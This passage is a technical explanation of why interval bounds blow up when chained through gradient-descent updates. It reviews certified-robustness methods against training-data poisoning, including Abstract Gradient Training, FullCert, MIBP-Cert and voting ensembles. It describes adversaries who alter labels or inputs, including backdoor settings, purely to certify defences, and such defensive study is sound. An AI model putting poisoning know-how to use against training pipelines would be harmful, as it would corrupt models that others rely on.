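The first value is 0, the second lies between 1 and 1.1, and every input u lies between 9.95 and 10.05. Revol ran the filter once in ordinary arithmetic with random inputs and once in interval arithmetic.

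| Step | Value in the ordinary run | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 13.60 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 22.46 | 117 |
| 20 | 9.15 | 3.2 × 10⁵ |
| 100 | 14.09 | 1.1 × 10³³ |
| 500 | 14.08 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷⁰ |

The real filter settles near 14. Even if the inputs vary within their range in the most damaging way, the true width eventually stays below 0.6. The interval widths, meanwhile, obey a recurrence of their own:

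wₙ = 1.8wₙ₋₁ + 0.9wₙ₋₂ + 0.0141

The minus sign has become a plus because subtracting an interval adds its width. In the real filter, the second term cancels most of the first. Widths cannot cancel because they are never negative.

Matrices express the same point more generally. If the last two values form a vector, each step multiplies it by a matrix A and adds an input. For Revol's filter, A has rows (0, 1) and (−0.9, 1.8). Each step multiplies the vector of widths by |A|, which is A with the minus signs removed from its entries. Under repeated multiplication by a matrix, the eventual growth factor per step is the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The spectral radius of A is 0.949, so initial differences die out, but that of |A| is 2.208, so the widths eventually more than double at each step.

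When a linear step A is repeated, the growth of the true set depends on the spectral radius of A, while the growth of the chained box depends on that of |A|. After n steps, the tightest box around the true set has widths |Aⁿ|w₀, where w₀ holds the starting widths, and the chained box has widths |A|ⁿw₀. Computing |Aⁿ| lets positive and negative contributions cancel before the minus signs are dropped, but chaining boxes drops the signs at every step and prevents this cancellation. For Moore's rotation by 45 degrees, A⁸ is the identity matrix, so eight steps leave the true set unchanged, but |A|⁸ multiplies the widths by 16.

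The spectral radius of |A| is never smaller than that of A. The two are equal if A has no negative entries or if it is triangular, meaning that each quantity depends only on itself and on those earlier in a fixed order. Revol collects results from Mayer and co-authors showing how the boxes behave depending on the spectral radius of |A|. If it is below 1, the boxes converge to a limiting box that doesn't depend on the starting one, and the chain remains useful indefinitely. If it is exactly 1, a limit exists only under further conditions on A. If it is above 1, the widths diverge.

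For a small linear system, one can instead compute exact bounds by following each extreme combination of starting value and constant input separately. Revol did this for four combinations, and the width of the resulting intervals stayed at about 1% of their midpoint. The number of combinations grows as 4ᵈ for a system with d variables, so a hundred variables would require about 10⁶⁰ runs.

### The same matrix in gradient descent with momentum

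Revol's recurrence also describes a common way of training models. Gradient descent with momentum adds to each step a fraction m of the previous movement:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − a∇L(θₙ) + m(θₙ − θₙ₋₁)

For a quadratic loss with curvature c and its minimum at θ*, the gradient is c(θ − θ*), and collecting terms gives

θₙ₊₁ = (1 + m − ac)θₙ − mθₙ₋₁ + acθ*.

With the common setting m = 0.9 and ac = 0.1 as before, the coefficients are 1.8 and −0.9, the same as the filter's. The filter's input range corresponds to an uncertainty of half a percent in the position of the minimum, which altered training data might cause. So a training run that converges to within a narrow band can have a sound step-by-step bound of width 10¹⁷⁰.

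Momentum is also a case of Moore's rotation. The eigenvalues of A are 0.9 ± 0.3i, so in suitable coordinates each update rotates the set of possible states by about 18 degrees and shrinks it by about 5%. The weight overshoots the minimum, returns and overshoots again by less. Enclosing the set in a new box at every update adds far more width than the 5% contraction removes.

For the same training run, how fast the box grows depends on which quantities the program bounds and how it writes the update. Training software usually stores the current weight θ and a velocity v instead of the last two weights. With θ measured from the minimum, the update is v′ = 0.9v − 0.1θ followed by θ′ = θ + v′. The second formula reuses θ, which already influenced v′, so the dependency problem returns. Substituting the first formula into the second gives θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.9v, which removes the problem.

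| Quantities in the box | Growth in width per update | Updates for a thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Last two weights | 2.208 | 9 |
| Weight and velocity, new velocity boxed first | 1.316 | 25 |
| Weight and velocity, terms collected | 1.200 | 38 |

The true deviations shrink a thousandfold in about 131 updates in every version. Choosing better quantities slows the growth of the bounds considerably, but after 500 updates even the best of these three boxes would be about 10³⁹ times as wide as its starting uncertainty, and the true contraction makes the overestimate larger still.

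The bounds would grow even if the starting weights and data were known exactly. Double-precision arithmetic introduces rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ for numbers near 1, and a sound program has to include them in the box. At a growth factor of 2.208 per update, these errors alone widen the box to 1 within about fifty updates. Each extra decimal digit of precision delays this by about three updates in the first version and thirteen in the third.

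### Plain gradient descent with many weights

Without momentum there is no rotation, because H is symmetric and so I − aH has only real eigenvalues. With two weights and a small learning rate, the spectral radii of A and |A| are equal, but this equality doesn't extend to larger models.

For example, a model might output the sum of its 100 weights, with a loss of half the squared error plus a weight decay penalty of half the sum of the squared weights. With a learning rate of 0.01, each update multiplies deviations in the weights by a matrix A with 0.98 on the diagonal and −0.01 everywhere else. The spectral radius of A is 0.99, but that of |A| is 1.97, because each row of |A| adds up to 0.98 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.97. If all the weights start with intervals of equal width, the chained box grows by a factor of 1.97 at every update and is about 3 × 10²⁹ times as wide after 100 updates.

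The first of these increases is real. A weight can start at the top of its interval while the other 99 start at the bottom, and the update then leaves it almost twice as far from the centre as any weight could start. The real weights cannot line up this way again, because the update has nearly fixed their sum. The true width of each interval then shrinks by about 1% per update, and after 100 updates it is 0.72 times the original. The chained box still allows for the worst combination at every update, although it is possible only at the first.

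The centred form gives almost no help here. Without it the factor would be 2.01 instead of 1.97, so nearly all the growth comes from wrapping. The reason is visible in a single row of |I − aH|. Write hᵢⱼ for the entries of H. If the learning rate is small enough to keep the diagonal entries of A from becoming negative, and all the widths are equal, an update multiplies the width for weight i by

1 − a(hᵢᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ |hᵢⱼ|).

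The interval shrinks only if the weight's own curvature exceeds the combined size of its interactions with all the other weights. In the example, its own curvature is 2 and the interactions add up to 99. Each interaction may be weak, but every added weight that affects the same output adds to their total.

A lower learning rate cannot turn growth into contraction, because it doesn't change the sign of the expression in brackets. As with Moore's square, smaller steps also mean more wrapping. If the rate is ten times smaller, the factor falls from 1.97 to 1.097 per update, but covering the same distance takes ten updates, which together multiply the width by 2.52.

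### From linear examples to real training

The loss of a neural network isn't quadratic, so the matrix A changes from one update to the next. The widths then follow the product of the matrices |A₁|, |A₂| and so on, and cancellation is lost in the same way. Nonlinearity also adds growth, because the program must use a derivative valid throughout the current box. A wider box contains a wider range of derivatives, which makes the next box wider still. In the two-weight model, the growth factor of the centred form rises from about 1.02 at the second update to 1.14 at the fourteenth.

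The mathematical theory mostly covers the linear case. Nedialkov and colleagues say that they could not extend their analysis to nonlinear equations, but they argue that a method that performs poorly on linear equations with constant coefficients will probably perform poorly elsewhere too. If a chain of boxes diverges on a linear example, such as training on a quadratic loss, it will probably also do poorly on a neural network, but converging on the linear example doesn't show that it will work on the network.

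Wrapping can also occur within a single update. According to Revol, Lohner's list of processes prone to wrapping includes discrete dynamical systems, such as training, and automatic differentiation, which computes gradients. Boxing a network's intermediate results after each layer replaces the entries of every weight matrix with their absolute values, so the tenfold growth per layer calculated earlier for certified regions has the same cause as the growth over updates.

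Bounds for differential equations can grow for a reason that does not apply to training. A solver replaces a continuous path with finite steps and must enclose the resulting error. Nedialkov and Jackson (2001), in *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's*, show that enclosing this error can make the widths of the bounds diverge even for a single decaying quantity, y′ = λy with λ negative, where wrapping is impossible. For the simplest method in their family, the width grows whenever |1 − s| + s²/2 exceeds 1, where s is the step length times |λ|. This happens for s above about 1.24, whereas the ordinary method without guaranteed bounds remains stable up to s = 2. A certificate for gradient descent applies to the discrete updates themselves, so it needs no term for this error.

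Nedialkov and Jackson also recast the wrapping effect as a question of stability, whereas earlier work mostly treated it as a search for shapes that fit the true set closely. In their analysis, the bounding method has its own error-propagation matrix, whose eigenvalues determine whether the bounds stay close to the true error. Whether a small excess at one step ruins the bounds therefore depends on whether later steps shrink or amplify it.

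Tightening the bound on each step therefore cannot stop the boxes from growing. In Moore's and Revol's examples, each box is already the smallest one that contains every possible result from the previous box, apart from rounding. A better method has to keep track of how the variables are related from one step to the next, as Lohner's rotated boxes and affine arithmetic do, or bound several steps together before drawing a box.

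## How far have guarantees been carried through neural network training?

Since 2024, researchers have chained enclosures through the training of neural networks. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most general of these methods, Abstract Gradient Training, which trains the model as usual and updates an enclosing box of weights alongside it.

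### One update of Abstract Gradient Training

The user first states what an adversary may do to the training data, such as altering up to n examples by moving each input by at most ε and each label by at most ν. The starting weights are known, so the first box is a single point. From the second update on, each weight is an interval.

Each update begins with the same layer-by-layer interval pass that bounds accuracy over a certified region, except that the inputs may now be intervals too. The program then goes backwards through the network to bound the gradient. For squared error, it starts from twice the difference between the prediction and label intervals and applies the same interval rules at each layer. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 0 or 1. If the unit's input interval contains zero, the program has to use the interval [0, 1] for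 the slope.

This gives two intervals for each example and each weight. One bounds the gradient if the example is clean, and a wider one bounds the gradient if the adversary has altered it. For each weight, the program finds the n examples where tampering could raise the upper end of the gradient most. It adds those increases to the sum of the clean upper ends and divides by the batch size. It computes the lower end the same way.

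This choice is separate for each weight, which loosens the bound. Suppose altering one example can raise only the first weight's gradient, and altering another can raise only the second's. An adversary limited to one example can cause only one of these increases, but the bound includes both. Because all n altered examples might fall in the same batch, the bound also allows n in every batch, although the final certificate covers only n in the whole dataset.

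Removal and replacement need a different calculation at this point. If the adversary can remove n examples, the upper bound drops the n smallest gradients and averages the rest. A replacement example could have a gradient of any size, so training has to clip every component of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. The upper bound then replaces the n smallest gradients with κ. The certificate applies only to a model trained with the same clipping.

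Finally, the program updates the box. Writing L and U for the ends of a weight's interval, G_L and G_U for the bounds on its average gradient, and a for the learning rate:

L′ = L − a·G_U and U′ = U − a·G_L.

A model with one weight, w, shows the whole calculation. It predicts wx, and its loss is half the squared error. Earlier updates have left w in [0.9, 1.1]. The batch contains three examples with x = 1 and label 1, and one with x = 2 and label 2. The adversary can shift one label by up to 0.5.

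For the first three examples, the error and the gradient both lie in [−0.1, 0.1]. For the fourth, the error lies in [−0.2, 0.2], and multiplying by x gives a gradient in [−0.4, 0.4]. Before any label is shifted, the upper bounds of the four gradients add up to 0.7. Shifting a label adds 0.5 to the gradient if x = 1 and 1.0 if x = 2, so the worst case is a shift in the fourth example's label. The upper bound on the average gradient is then (0.7 + 1.0)/4 = 0.425, and the lower bound is −0.425. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new interval is [0.8575, 1.1425].

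The reachable weights actually lie in [0.8925, 1.1075]. Without tampering, this update reduces w's distance from 1 by 17.5%, but the interval calculation increases the endpoints' distance from 1 by the same percentage. If the batch is repeated, the true interval always stays within about [0.857, 1.143], while the computed interval reaches about [−5.0, 7.0] after 20 updates.

Subtracting L′ from U′ shows why this happens in every model:

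U′ − L′ = (U − L) + a(G_U − G_L).

The last term can't be negative, so no interval ever becomes narrower. This is the dependency problem again. It occurs in the last line of the algorithm, so better bounds on the gradient can only slow the growth.

Sosnin and colleagues tried to tighten the bounds on the forward pass by extending CROWN, an established method that bounds each output by linear functions of the inputs, to networks whose weights are intervals. This gave tighter bounds than plain intervals for deeper networks, but plain intervals sometimes did better for shallow, wide ones. Their program therefore computes both and keeps the tighter bound for each quantity.

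### FullCert and the onset of divergence

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, use the same kind of box against an adversary who can slightly alter every training example and the test input. They derive the growth formula above and conclude that training with intervals starts to diverge as soon as the box contains the optimum.

For the loss ½θ², whose optimum is 0, ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies every weight by 0.9 at each step. The starting interval is [1, 2].

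| Updates | Computed interval | True interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1.00, 2.00] | [1.00, 2.00] |
| 3 | [0.43, 1.76] | [0.73, 1.46] |
| 6 | [−0.09, 1.68] | [0.53, 1.06] |
| 10 | [−0.77, 1.82] | [0.35, 0.70] |
| 20 | [−3.18, 3.55] | [0.12, 0.24] |

The computed interval widens from the start, but at first both ends move towards the optimum. At the sixth update the lower end passes zero, and from then on the upper end rises again, because the interval now contains weights with negative gradients and the upper bound has to cover the case where the largest weight has one.

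The general argument adapts a standard convergence proof. Gradient descent approaches the optimum θ* if (θ − θ*) times the gradient is positive, apart from a smaller term due to the finite step size. In the example, this product is θ², which is never negative. Interval arithmetic gives [1, 2] × [1, 2] = [1, 4] at the start, but the later product [−0.09, 1.68] × [−0.09, 1.68] has a lower bound of −0.15, so the proof no longer guarantees progress. Lorenz and colleagues present the argument as a sketch, for a loss with a single optimum and gradients computed on the full dataset.

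Lorenz and colleagues trained a small network to separate the two interleaved half circles of points in Two-Moons, a synthetic dataset. Certified accuracy, the share of test points that every model in the final box classifies correctly, averaged 83.9% when the adversary could move each coordinate by 0.0001, 82.2% at 0.001, 71.5% at 0.01 and 36.7% at 0.1. The standard deviation over ten runs rose from 3.6 to 14.8 points because some runs at the larger settings failed to converge. The researchers think one of the two effects in their analysis is the likely cause.

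They conclude that training should use few updates and small steps, but these goals conflict because smaller steps mean more updates. When they varied the learning rate from 0.01 to 10, certified accuracy stayed between 71% and 75% and was highest at a rate of 1. They attribute the slight gain at higher rates to fewer updates.

Starting near the end of training also helps. When models were first trained to various levels on 100 clean examples and then trained further with intervals, the better starting models reached higher final certified accuracy. Without this initial training, the method reached 75% on Two-Moons and 60% on telling handwritten ones from sevens, where guessing would give about 50%. The 60% result covers changes of only 0.0001 to each pixel.

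### Solving each update exactly

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), a second method from the same group, removes the slack within each update by writing the forward pass, loss, backward pass and weight update as constraints in one optimisation problem. The problem contains products of unknowns, such as a weight times an activation, and yes-or-no variables that record whether each ReLU unit is active. A commercial solver then finds the smallest and largest possible value of each updated weight, so a model with m weights needs 2m searches per update.

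Their small example shows the gain. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 2. One hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂, the other computes x₁ − x₂ and replaces negative results with zero, and the output is the second minus the first. Interval arithmetic puts the first unit in [0, 4] and the second in [0, 2], so the output lies in [−4, 2]. But x₁ − x₂ is at most x₁ + x₂, so the second unit never exceeds the first, and the exact range is [−4, 0].

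In principle, the same optimisation problem could extend across the whole run, but Lorenz and colleagues judge this computationally infeasible. After each update, they keep only the interval for each weight, and the next problem starts from those intervals.

The table gives certified accuracy on Two-Moons, in percent.

| Largest change to each coordinate | Abstract Gradient Training | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
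|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| 0.001 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 82.0 |
| 0.01 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 81.4 |

Exact updates make no difference for very small perturbations but a large difference for perturbations of 0.01. The comparison with Abstract Gradient Training is fairer than the one with FullCert, because Lorenz and colleagues reran Abstract Gradient Training in a matching setup but copied the FullCert figures from the earlier paper. Training in that paper could take up to 1,000 updates, while MIBP-Cert typically took between five and ten.

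The MIBP-Cert paper also cites its method's small standard deviations, 0.05 to 0.06, as evidence of stability. The FullCert deviations, 3.6 to 11.2, are in percentage points. The MIBP-Cert figures are almost certainly fractions of 1, because one test example in a set of 200 changes accuracy by half a percentage point. If so, MIBP-Cert's standard deviations are 5 to 6 percentage points, which is lower than FullCert's at the largest perturbation but not at the two smaller ones.

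The advantage held on other small datasets. For a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, certified accuracy at a perturbation of 0.001 was 94%, compared with 83% for FullCert. At 0.01 it was 51%, compared with 38%.

An exact formulation can also describe errors that don't fit into a box. Some of the 714 adults over 50 in one survey had not answered questions about their mental health. Lorenz and colleagues proved that 98.6% of the model's test predictions would stay the same whatever valid values the missing answers took. When they assumed that respondents might have rated their mental health one level too high, the figure was 91.5%. The model was right only 56.3% of the time even with accurate data, so these certificates mostly show that its predictions are stable.

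Running time rises steeply with network size. One pass over 100 training points took 4.8 seconds for a network with 102 weights and 27.7 seconds for one with 152. In a separate comparison, a pass took 19 seconds with MIBP-Cert and about 0.01 seconds with FullCert.

### Exact boxes can still diverge

Lorenz and colleagues argue that exact updates avoid the divergence found in FullCert. The solver keeps the old weight and its gradient linked, so intervals can shrink. It also includes only pairs of weights and gradients that can actually occur, so if the loss is convex, the product in the convergence proof stays positive for every weight vector in the box. They report no divergence in practice.

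The argument establishes that every point in the box moves closer to the optimum, but it doesn't cover the points added when the program draws a new box around the results. These added points can make the boxes diverge, even in a linear model with three weights. In one such model, each of the three inputs has a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.8. If the loss is half the mean squared error, its matrix H of second derivatives has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, so the loss is convex and has a single optimum.

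With a learning rate of 0.1, an update multiplies the deviations from the optimum by the matrix I − 0.1H, which has 0.9 on the diagonal and −0.08 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.74, 0.98 and 0.98, so the distance between any two training runs shrinks by at least 2% at every update. Now let each weight deviate by up to 1 in either direction. The first weight's new deviation is

0.9d₁ − 0.08d₂ − 0.08d₃,

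and its exact maximum is 0.9 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 1.06, which occurs at the corner (1, −1, −1). By symmetry, the other two weights have the same maximum. The exact one-step box is therefore 6% wider than the old one.

The corner (1, −1, −1) moves to (1.06, −0.9, −0.9), and its distance from the optimum falls from 1.73 to 1.66, as the convergence proof requires. But the new box also has a corner at (1.06, −1.06, −1.06), 1.84 from the optimum, which no point in the old box could reach. The next update starts from this new box, including that corner. After 100 updates, the chain of exact boxes is 339 times as wide as the first box, while the smallest box around the reachable weights is 0.18 times as wide as the first.

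Exact updates eliminate the dependency problem within each update but not the wrapping effect between updates, so the growth in width still depends on |A| rather than A. A falling learning rate slows the growth, but if the rates sum to infinity, as the standard convergence proof requires, the width still grows without limit. At 6% growth per update, ten updates would widen a box by only about 80%, so the effect would be hard to notice in runs as short as those of Lorenz and colleagues.

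### Bounding several updates together

In their later paper, Sosnin and colleagues measured how much precision is lost by enclosing the possible weights in a box between updates. They trained a classifier with ten weights on 128 points from two interleaved half circles, making seven passes in batches of 64, for a total of 14 updates. The adversary could flip one label.

They divided the run into windows. The solver treats all the updates in a window as one problem and finds the smallest and largest value of each weight at the end of the window. The next window starts from the box formed by these ranges. The table gives the sum of the final widths of all ten intervals. The last two columns use an exact formulation, while the linear version replaces every product and every yes-or-no choice with looser linear constraints.

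| Updates per window | Plain intervals | Linear version | Exact formulation | Time for the exact formulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 339.7 | 311.3 | 198.5 | 290 s |
| 3 | – | 275.4 | 79.0 | 54,192 s (15.1 hours) |
| 5 | – | 243.7 | 52.2 | 54,634 s (15.2 hours) |
| 7 | – | 228.5 | 65.1 | 67,847 s (18.8 hours) |
| 14 (whole run) | – | 207.7 | 15.3 | 3,240 s (54 minutes) |

Plain intervals took 2.2 seconds. The true value is 15.3. Sosnin and colleagues also retrained the classifier with each of the 128 labels flipped in turn. For every weight, one flip reached the lower end of its interval and another reached the upper end.

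The first row of the exact formulation uses the same approach as MIBP-Cert, computing each update exactly and then enclosing the result in a box. Its bounds are about 42% narrower than those from plain intervals. Treating the whole run as one problem makes them another 13 times narrower, so most of the looseness that remains after exact updates comes from the information the boxes discard.

A box loses the links between the weights, which causes the wrapping effect. It also doesn't record which label the adversary flipped, so the bound has to allow for a different flip in each new window. With one update per window, the bound covers 14 separate flips, although the adversary has only one. The experiment doesn't show how much of the looseness comes from each problem, and a better-shaped enclosure of the weights would by itself fix only the wrapping effect.

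The result for windows of seven is worse than for windows of five, probably partly because of a time limit. The solver had at most 3,600 seconds for each search, after which it returned the best bound it had proved so far, which is valid but may be loose. It also appears to have run out of time for windows of three. There, the exact formulation gave 79.0, while a looser version that replaced the products with linear constraints but kept the yes-or-no choices gave a slightly better 78.2. A looser problem can't have a tighter solution, so the solver must have stopped some of the exact searches early. Even with unlimited time, windows of seven might not beat windows of five, because the two chains draw their boxes at different points in the run.

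Solving the whole run took far less time than solving windows of three, five or seven. The whole run starts from known weights, and the only uncertainty is which label, if any, the adversary flips, so there are 129 possible histories. A later window starts from a box containing infinitely many weight vectors, and the solver has to bound all of them.

The linear version improves much less with longer windows. Over the whole run it gives a width of 207.7, which is worse than taking exact updates one at a time. Its constraints allow fractional choices, such as a hundredth of a flip on each of a hundred labels. Restoring the yes-or-no choices while keeping the products linear reduces the whole-run width to 16.6. A long window therefore helps little if the bounds inside it are loose.

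Longer windows also help in the three-weight example. Over 70 updates, exact boxes grow by a factor of 59 if the program draws one after every update, 5.6 if it draws one after every fifth update, and 3.0 if it draws one after every seventh. With windows of 14 updates, the boxes stop growing because the true contraction over each window outweighs the added corners. A slower contraction would need longer windows.

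These results come from a model so small that retraining it 128 times gives the answer. Retraining can't do this when the adversary can make continuous changes or choose many examples, and the optimisation problem soon becomes too large. Its number of binary variables grows with the product of hidden units, batch size and updates. For a network with 50 hidden units, batches of 10,000 and 200 updates, that is on the order of 100 million variables.

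### Larger models and short runs

For larger problems, Sosnin and colleagues use plain interval methods, sometimes with CROWN. The table shows the number of updates in their runs, calculated from dataset size, batch size and number of passes.

| Task | Part of the model in the box | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Household power use | Whole network, 50 hidden units | At most 205 |
| Handwritten digits | Linear model on 32 features | 3 |
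| Retinal scans | Final dense layer | About 4 to 6 |
| Steering a car | Dense layers | At most 8 |
| Film reviews | 100-unit network on fixed GPT-2 embeddings | 3 |

The runs are deliberately short because, according to Sosnin and colleagues, useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. A larger batch helps because the n altered examples make up a smaller share of the average gradient and because each pass has fewer updates.

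The household power task has about two million records, and the network predicts a continuous quantity. The bounds on its error remained useful even when the adversary could slightly alter all 10,000 records in a batch. They loosened as the network became wider or deeper. A higher learning rate sped up learning but also made the bounds loosen faster. When Sosnin and colleagues simulated attacks designed to stop the model from learning a particular record, every run stayed well within the bounds.

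The retinal-scan experiment started with a network that could tell normal eyes from abnormal ones but had never seen drusen, a rare abnormality. Only the final layer was then trained, on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen and could be corrupted. If the adversary could change each pixel by 0.02 in about 500 of the drusen scans per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell below the original network's accuracy, so the certificate no longer showed that the extra training had helped. Mislabelling alone had the same effect at about 600 scans per batch, a fifth of those with drusen.

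Their largest network is PilotNet, which predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. They trained it on five videos, then adapted its dense layers to a sixth with difficult lighting, assuming an adversary might have shifted some of the recorded angles. Accuracy on the new video improved. The guaranteed error worsened as more labels were altered, at a rate that depended strongly on the size of each shift. The earlier layers don't widen the box because their weights stay fixed.

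The extra computation was small for most of these tasks. A PilotNet update took 53 seconds instead of 42, and a household power update took 0.25 seconds instead of 0.12. The exception was the retinal scans, where an update took 0.96 seconds instead of 0.10.

A guarantee that covers only a few updates is sometimes still useful. Differentially private prediction adds random noise to a model's outputs so that an observer cannot tell whether any one person's data was used in training. The usual method sets the amount of noise by the largest change that one person could cause in any prediction on any dataset. Sosnin and colleagues instead certify how many training examples could be replaced without changing a given prediction, and add less noise when that number is high. On film reviews and two other tasks, accuracy stayed close to the noise-free level at privacy budgets up to ten times stricter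 than the usual method allowed.

### Voting across separate models

The same papers compare Abstract Gradient Training with a method that avoids bounding the training process. Deep Partition Aggregation, by Levine and Feizi, divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. Altering one example affects only the shard that contains it, so it can change at most one vote.

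Suppose 1,800 of 3,000 models vote for one digit and 1,200 for another. Each altered example can move at most one vote from the first digit to the second, which reduces the lead by two. An adversary who alters 299 examples therefore cannot change the result. The proof assumes that every affected model could vote for any digit, so the guarantee does not depend on the number of training updates.

The comparison used handwritten digits with flipped labels. Sosnin and colleagues report that Abstract Gradient Training did not give the better guarantee in any setting. It did outperform randomised smoothing, a method for linear models that relies on random noise, but only when few labels were flipped. Abstract Gradient Training was certifying a linear model after only three updates, which is a favourable case for chained boxes.

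Voting requires training 3,000 models, which took about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for Abstract Gradient Training. Every prediction then requires running all 3,000. Each model learns from only a small part of the data, here about 20 images. The guarantee applies to the vote, so it doesn't cover a single model that someone has already decided to use.

Voting also doesn't protect against an adversary who can slightly alter every training example, as in FullCert, because every shard is then affected and any vote could change. According to Sosnin and colleagues, it can't handle backdoor attacks either, where the adversary alters the input at test time as well as the training data. They suggest combining voting with bounds on each model's training, which could show that some votes would stay the same even if their shards contained altered data.

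## How much does a better-shaped enclosure help?

A box keeps its sides parallel to the axes however an update moves the weights inside it. The natural fix is to use a shape that turns and stretches with the weights. This removes nearly all of the wrapping effect for linear updates of two or three variables, but in tests with 10 and 100 variables most of the methods failed within fifty steps.

### Parallelepipeds

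A linear update turns a box into a parallelepiped, a box with slanted sides. A program can store a parallelepiped as a centre, a matrix B whose columns give the directions of the edges, and a box r of coefficients. If the update multiplies deviations from the centre by a matrix A, the program replaces B with AB and keeps r unchanged, so Moore's rotating square stays a square of the same size.

The difficulty comes from the uncertainty that each update adds, such as rounding errors or altered data. This uncertainty is a small box with sides parallel to the axes, and the program has to express it in the directions of B, which means multiplying it by the inverse of B. Suppose the edges point along (1, 1) and (1, 0.99). To reach the point (0, ε), the two coefficients must be 100ε and −100ε, because the contributions from the two edges almost cancel. But a box of coefficients lets them vary independently,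 so the enclosure must also contain the point where both are 100ε, about 280ε from the origin.

The enclosure's edges become nearly parallel when an update shrinks some directions faster than others, as gradient descent does whenever the curvature differs between directions. If each update multiplies lengths by 0.9 in one direction and by 0.5 in a perpendicular one, the condition number of B (the ratio of its greatest stretching to its least) grows by a factor of 1.8 per update and passes 10¹⁶, roughly the limit of double precision, after 63 updates. Neher and colleagues say the method works well only if all the eigenvalues have the same magnitude, and they regard breakdown as the normal outcome.

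Momentum is an easier case. With m = 0.9, every direction for which ac is between about 0.003 and 3.8 has a complex pair of eigenvalues with the same magnitude, √0.9. But a flat direction, such as the one along the curve xy = 1 in the two-weight model, has eigenvalues 1 and 0.9, and the gap between those two alone makes B unusable after about 350 updates.

### Lohner's QR method

Lohner's remedy is to give up the exact parallelepiped and wrap it in a rotated box, whose edges are always perpendicular. Let the update be x′ = Ax + b, where b is a vector of intervals. The program stores a centre c, an orthogonal matrix Q (one whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1) and a box r around zero. The enclosure consists of all points c + Qy with y in r. Starting with Q₀ = I, each step works as follows:

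1. Move the centre to cₙ₊₁ = Acₙ + mid(b), where mid(b) is the midpoint of b.
2. Factor the matrix AQₙ into Qₙ₊₁Rₙ₊₁, where Qₙ₊₁ is orthogonal and Rₙ₊₁ is upper triangular, with zeros below the diagonal.
3. Compute the new box rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ₊₁rₙ + Qₙ₊₁ᵀ(b − mid(b)).

Lohner also sorts the columns of AQₙ by length before factoring, so that the longest edge of the new box lies along the longest edge of the parallelepiped.

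Orthogonal coordinates solve the problem of near-parallel edges. The inverse of Q is its transpose, so the program never has to invert a nearly singular matrix. In d dimensions, a new error of size ε widens the rotated box at most √d times as much as it would widen an axis-aligned one.

The triangular matrix R deals with the other half of the problem. The widths of r now follow |R| instead of |A|, and taking absolute values doesn't change the spectral radius of a triangular matrix. Nedialkov and colleagues note that when the eigenvalues of A have distinct magnitudes, the diagonal of |Rₙ| converges to those magnitudes. So the boxes eventually grow or shrink at the same rate as the true set.

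For a quadratic loss, the ideal coordinate axes are the eigenvectors of H, which are perpendicular because H is symmetric. In the earlier example with three correlated weights, exact boxes grew 339-fold over 100 updates, while the true widths shrank to 0.18 of their original size. A box with its sides along the eigenvectors, converted back to bounds on single weights at the end, gives widths of at most 0.22 of the original size.

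Neher and colleagues compared the three shapes on linear differential equations with three variables, starting from intervals of width 0.002 and trying to reach time 100.

| Behaviour of the solutions | Ordinary boxes | Parallelepipeds | QR method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction at different rates | Reached 100 | Stopped at 52.6 | Reached 100 |
| Rotation | Stopped at 76.5 | Reached 100 | Reached 100 |
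| Contraction and rotation | Stopped at 85.5 | Stopped at 75.2 | Reached 100 |

Ordinary boxes succeeded under contraction partly by luck. Reversing the sign of one variable in that equation removes every negative entry from A, the matrix that advances the solution, so A and |A| have the same spectral radius. No sign reversal does this for the three correlated weights, where boxes explode even though the update is also a contraction.

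### A condition number that enters once

Nedialkov and Jackson, in *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, derived a bound on the widths that Lohner's method produces. Let P be a matrix of eigenvectors of A, cond(P) its condition number and ρ(A) the spectral radius of A. In the form that Revol gives, their result limits the contribution of the starting widths after n steps to

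cond(P) · ρ(A)ⁿ · (starting width).

Revol also derives a bound for simpler methods that choose one rotated coordinate system at the start and keep it. After n steps, the factor in that bound is (cond(P) · ρ(A))ⁿ, so the condition number multiplies the bound at every step. With a condition number of 10 and a spectral radius of 0.95, Lohner's bound falls below the starting width after 45 steps, while the bound for fixed coordinates grows 9.5-fold at each step. These are upper limits, and the actual widths can be much smaller. For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, cond(P) is 1, so the two bounds are the same.

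The result assumes that the eigenvalues have distinct magnitudes. Momentum produces complex pairs, whose two eigenvalues have equal magnitude, so the R matrices never converge. For a dominant complex pair, Nedialkov and Jackson prove only that the spectral radius of |Rₙ| is at least that of A, although in their examples the error was normally not much larger than that of an ordinary solver.

In the momentum example with one weight, the entry of Rₙ above the diagonal changes sign as the coordinates turn, so its effects largely cancel in the real system, but the widths add up their magnitudes. The overestimate therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates, and a contraction of 5% per update eventually outweighs that growth. *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* (Kühn, 1998) likewise reports that the QR method handles pure rotations very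 well but produces linear overestimation on average problems. It also gives a simple system on which the method's overestimate grows exponentially.

A compromise called blunting tilts the slanted edges of the parallelepiped slightly apart. Nedialkov and colleagues found that it propagated errors substantially better than the QR method on an example with a dominant complex pair of eigenvalues, but worse in other cases. They could give no general rule for how far to tilt the edges.

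### Affine arithmetic and zonotopes

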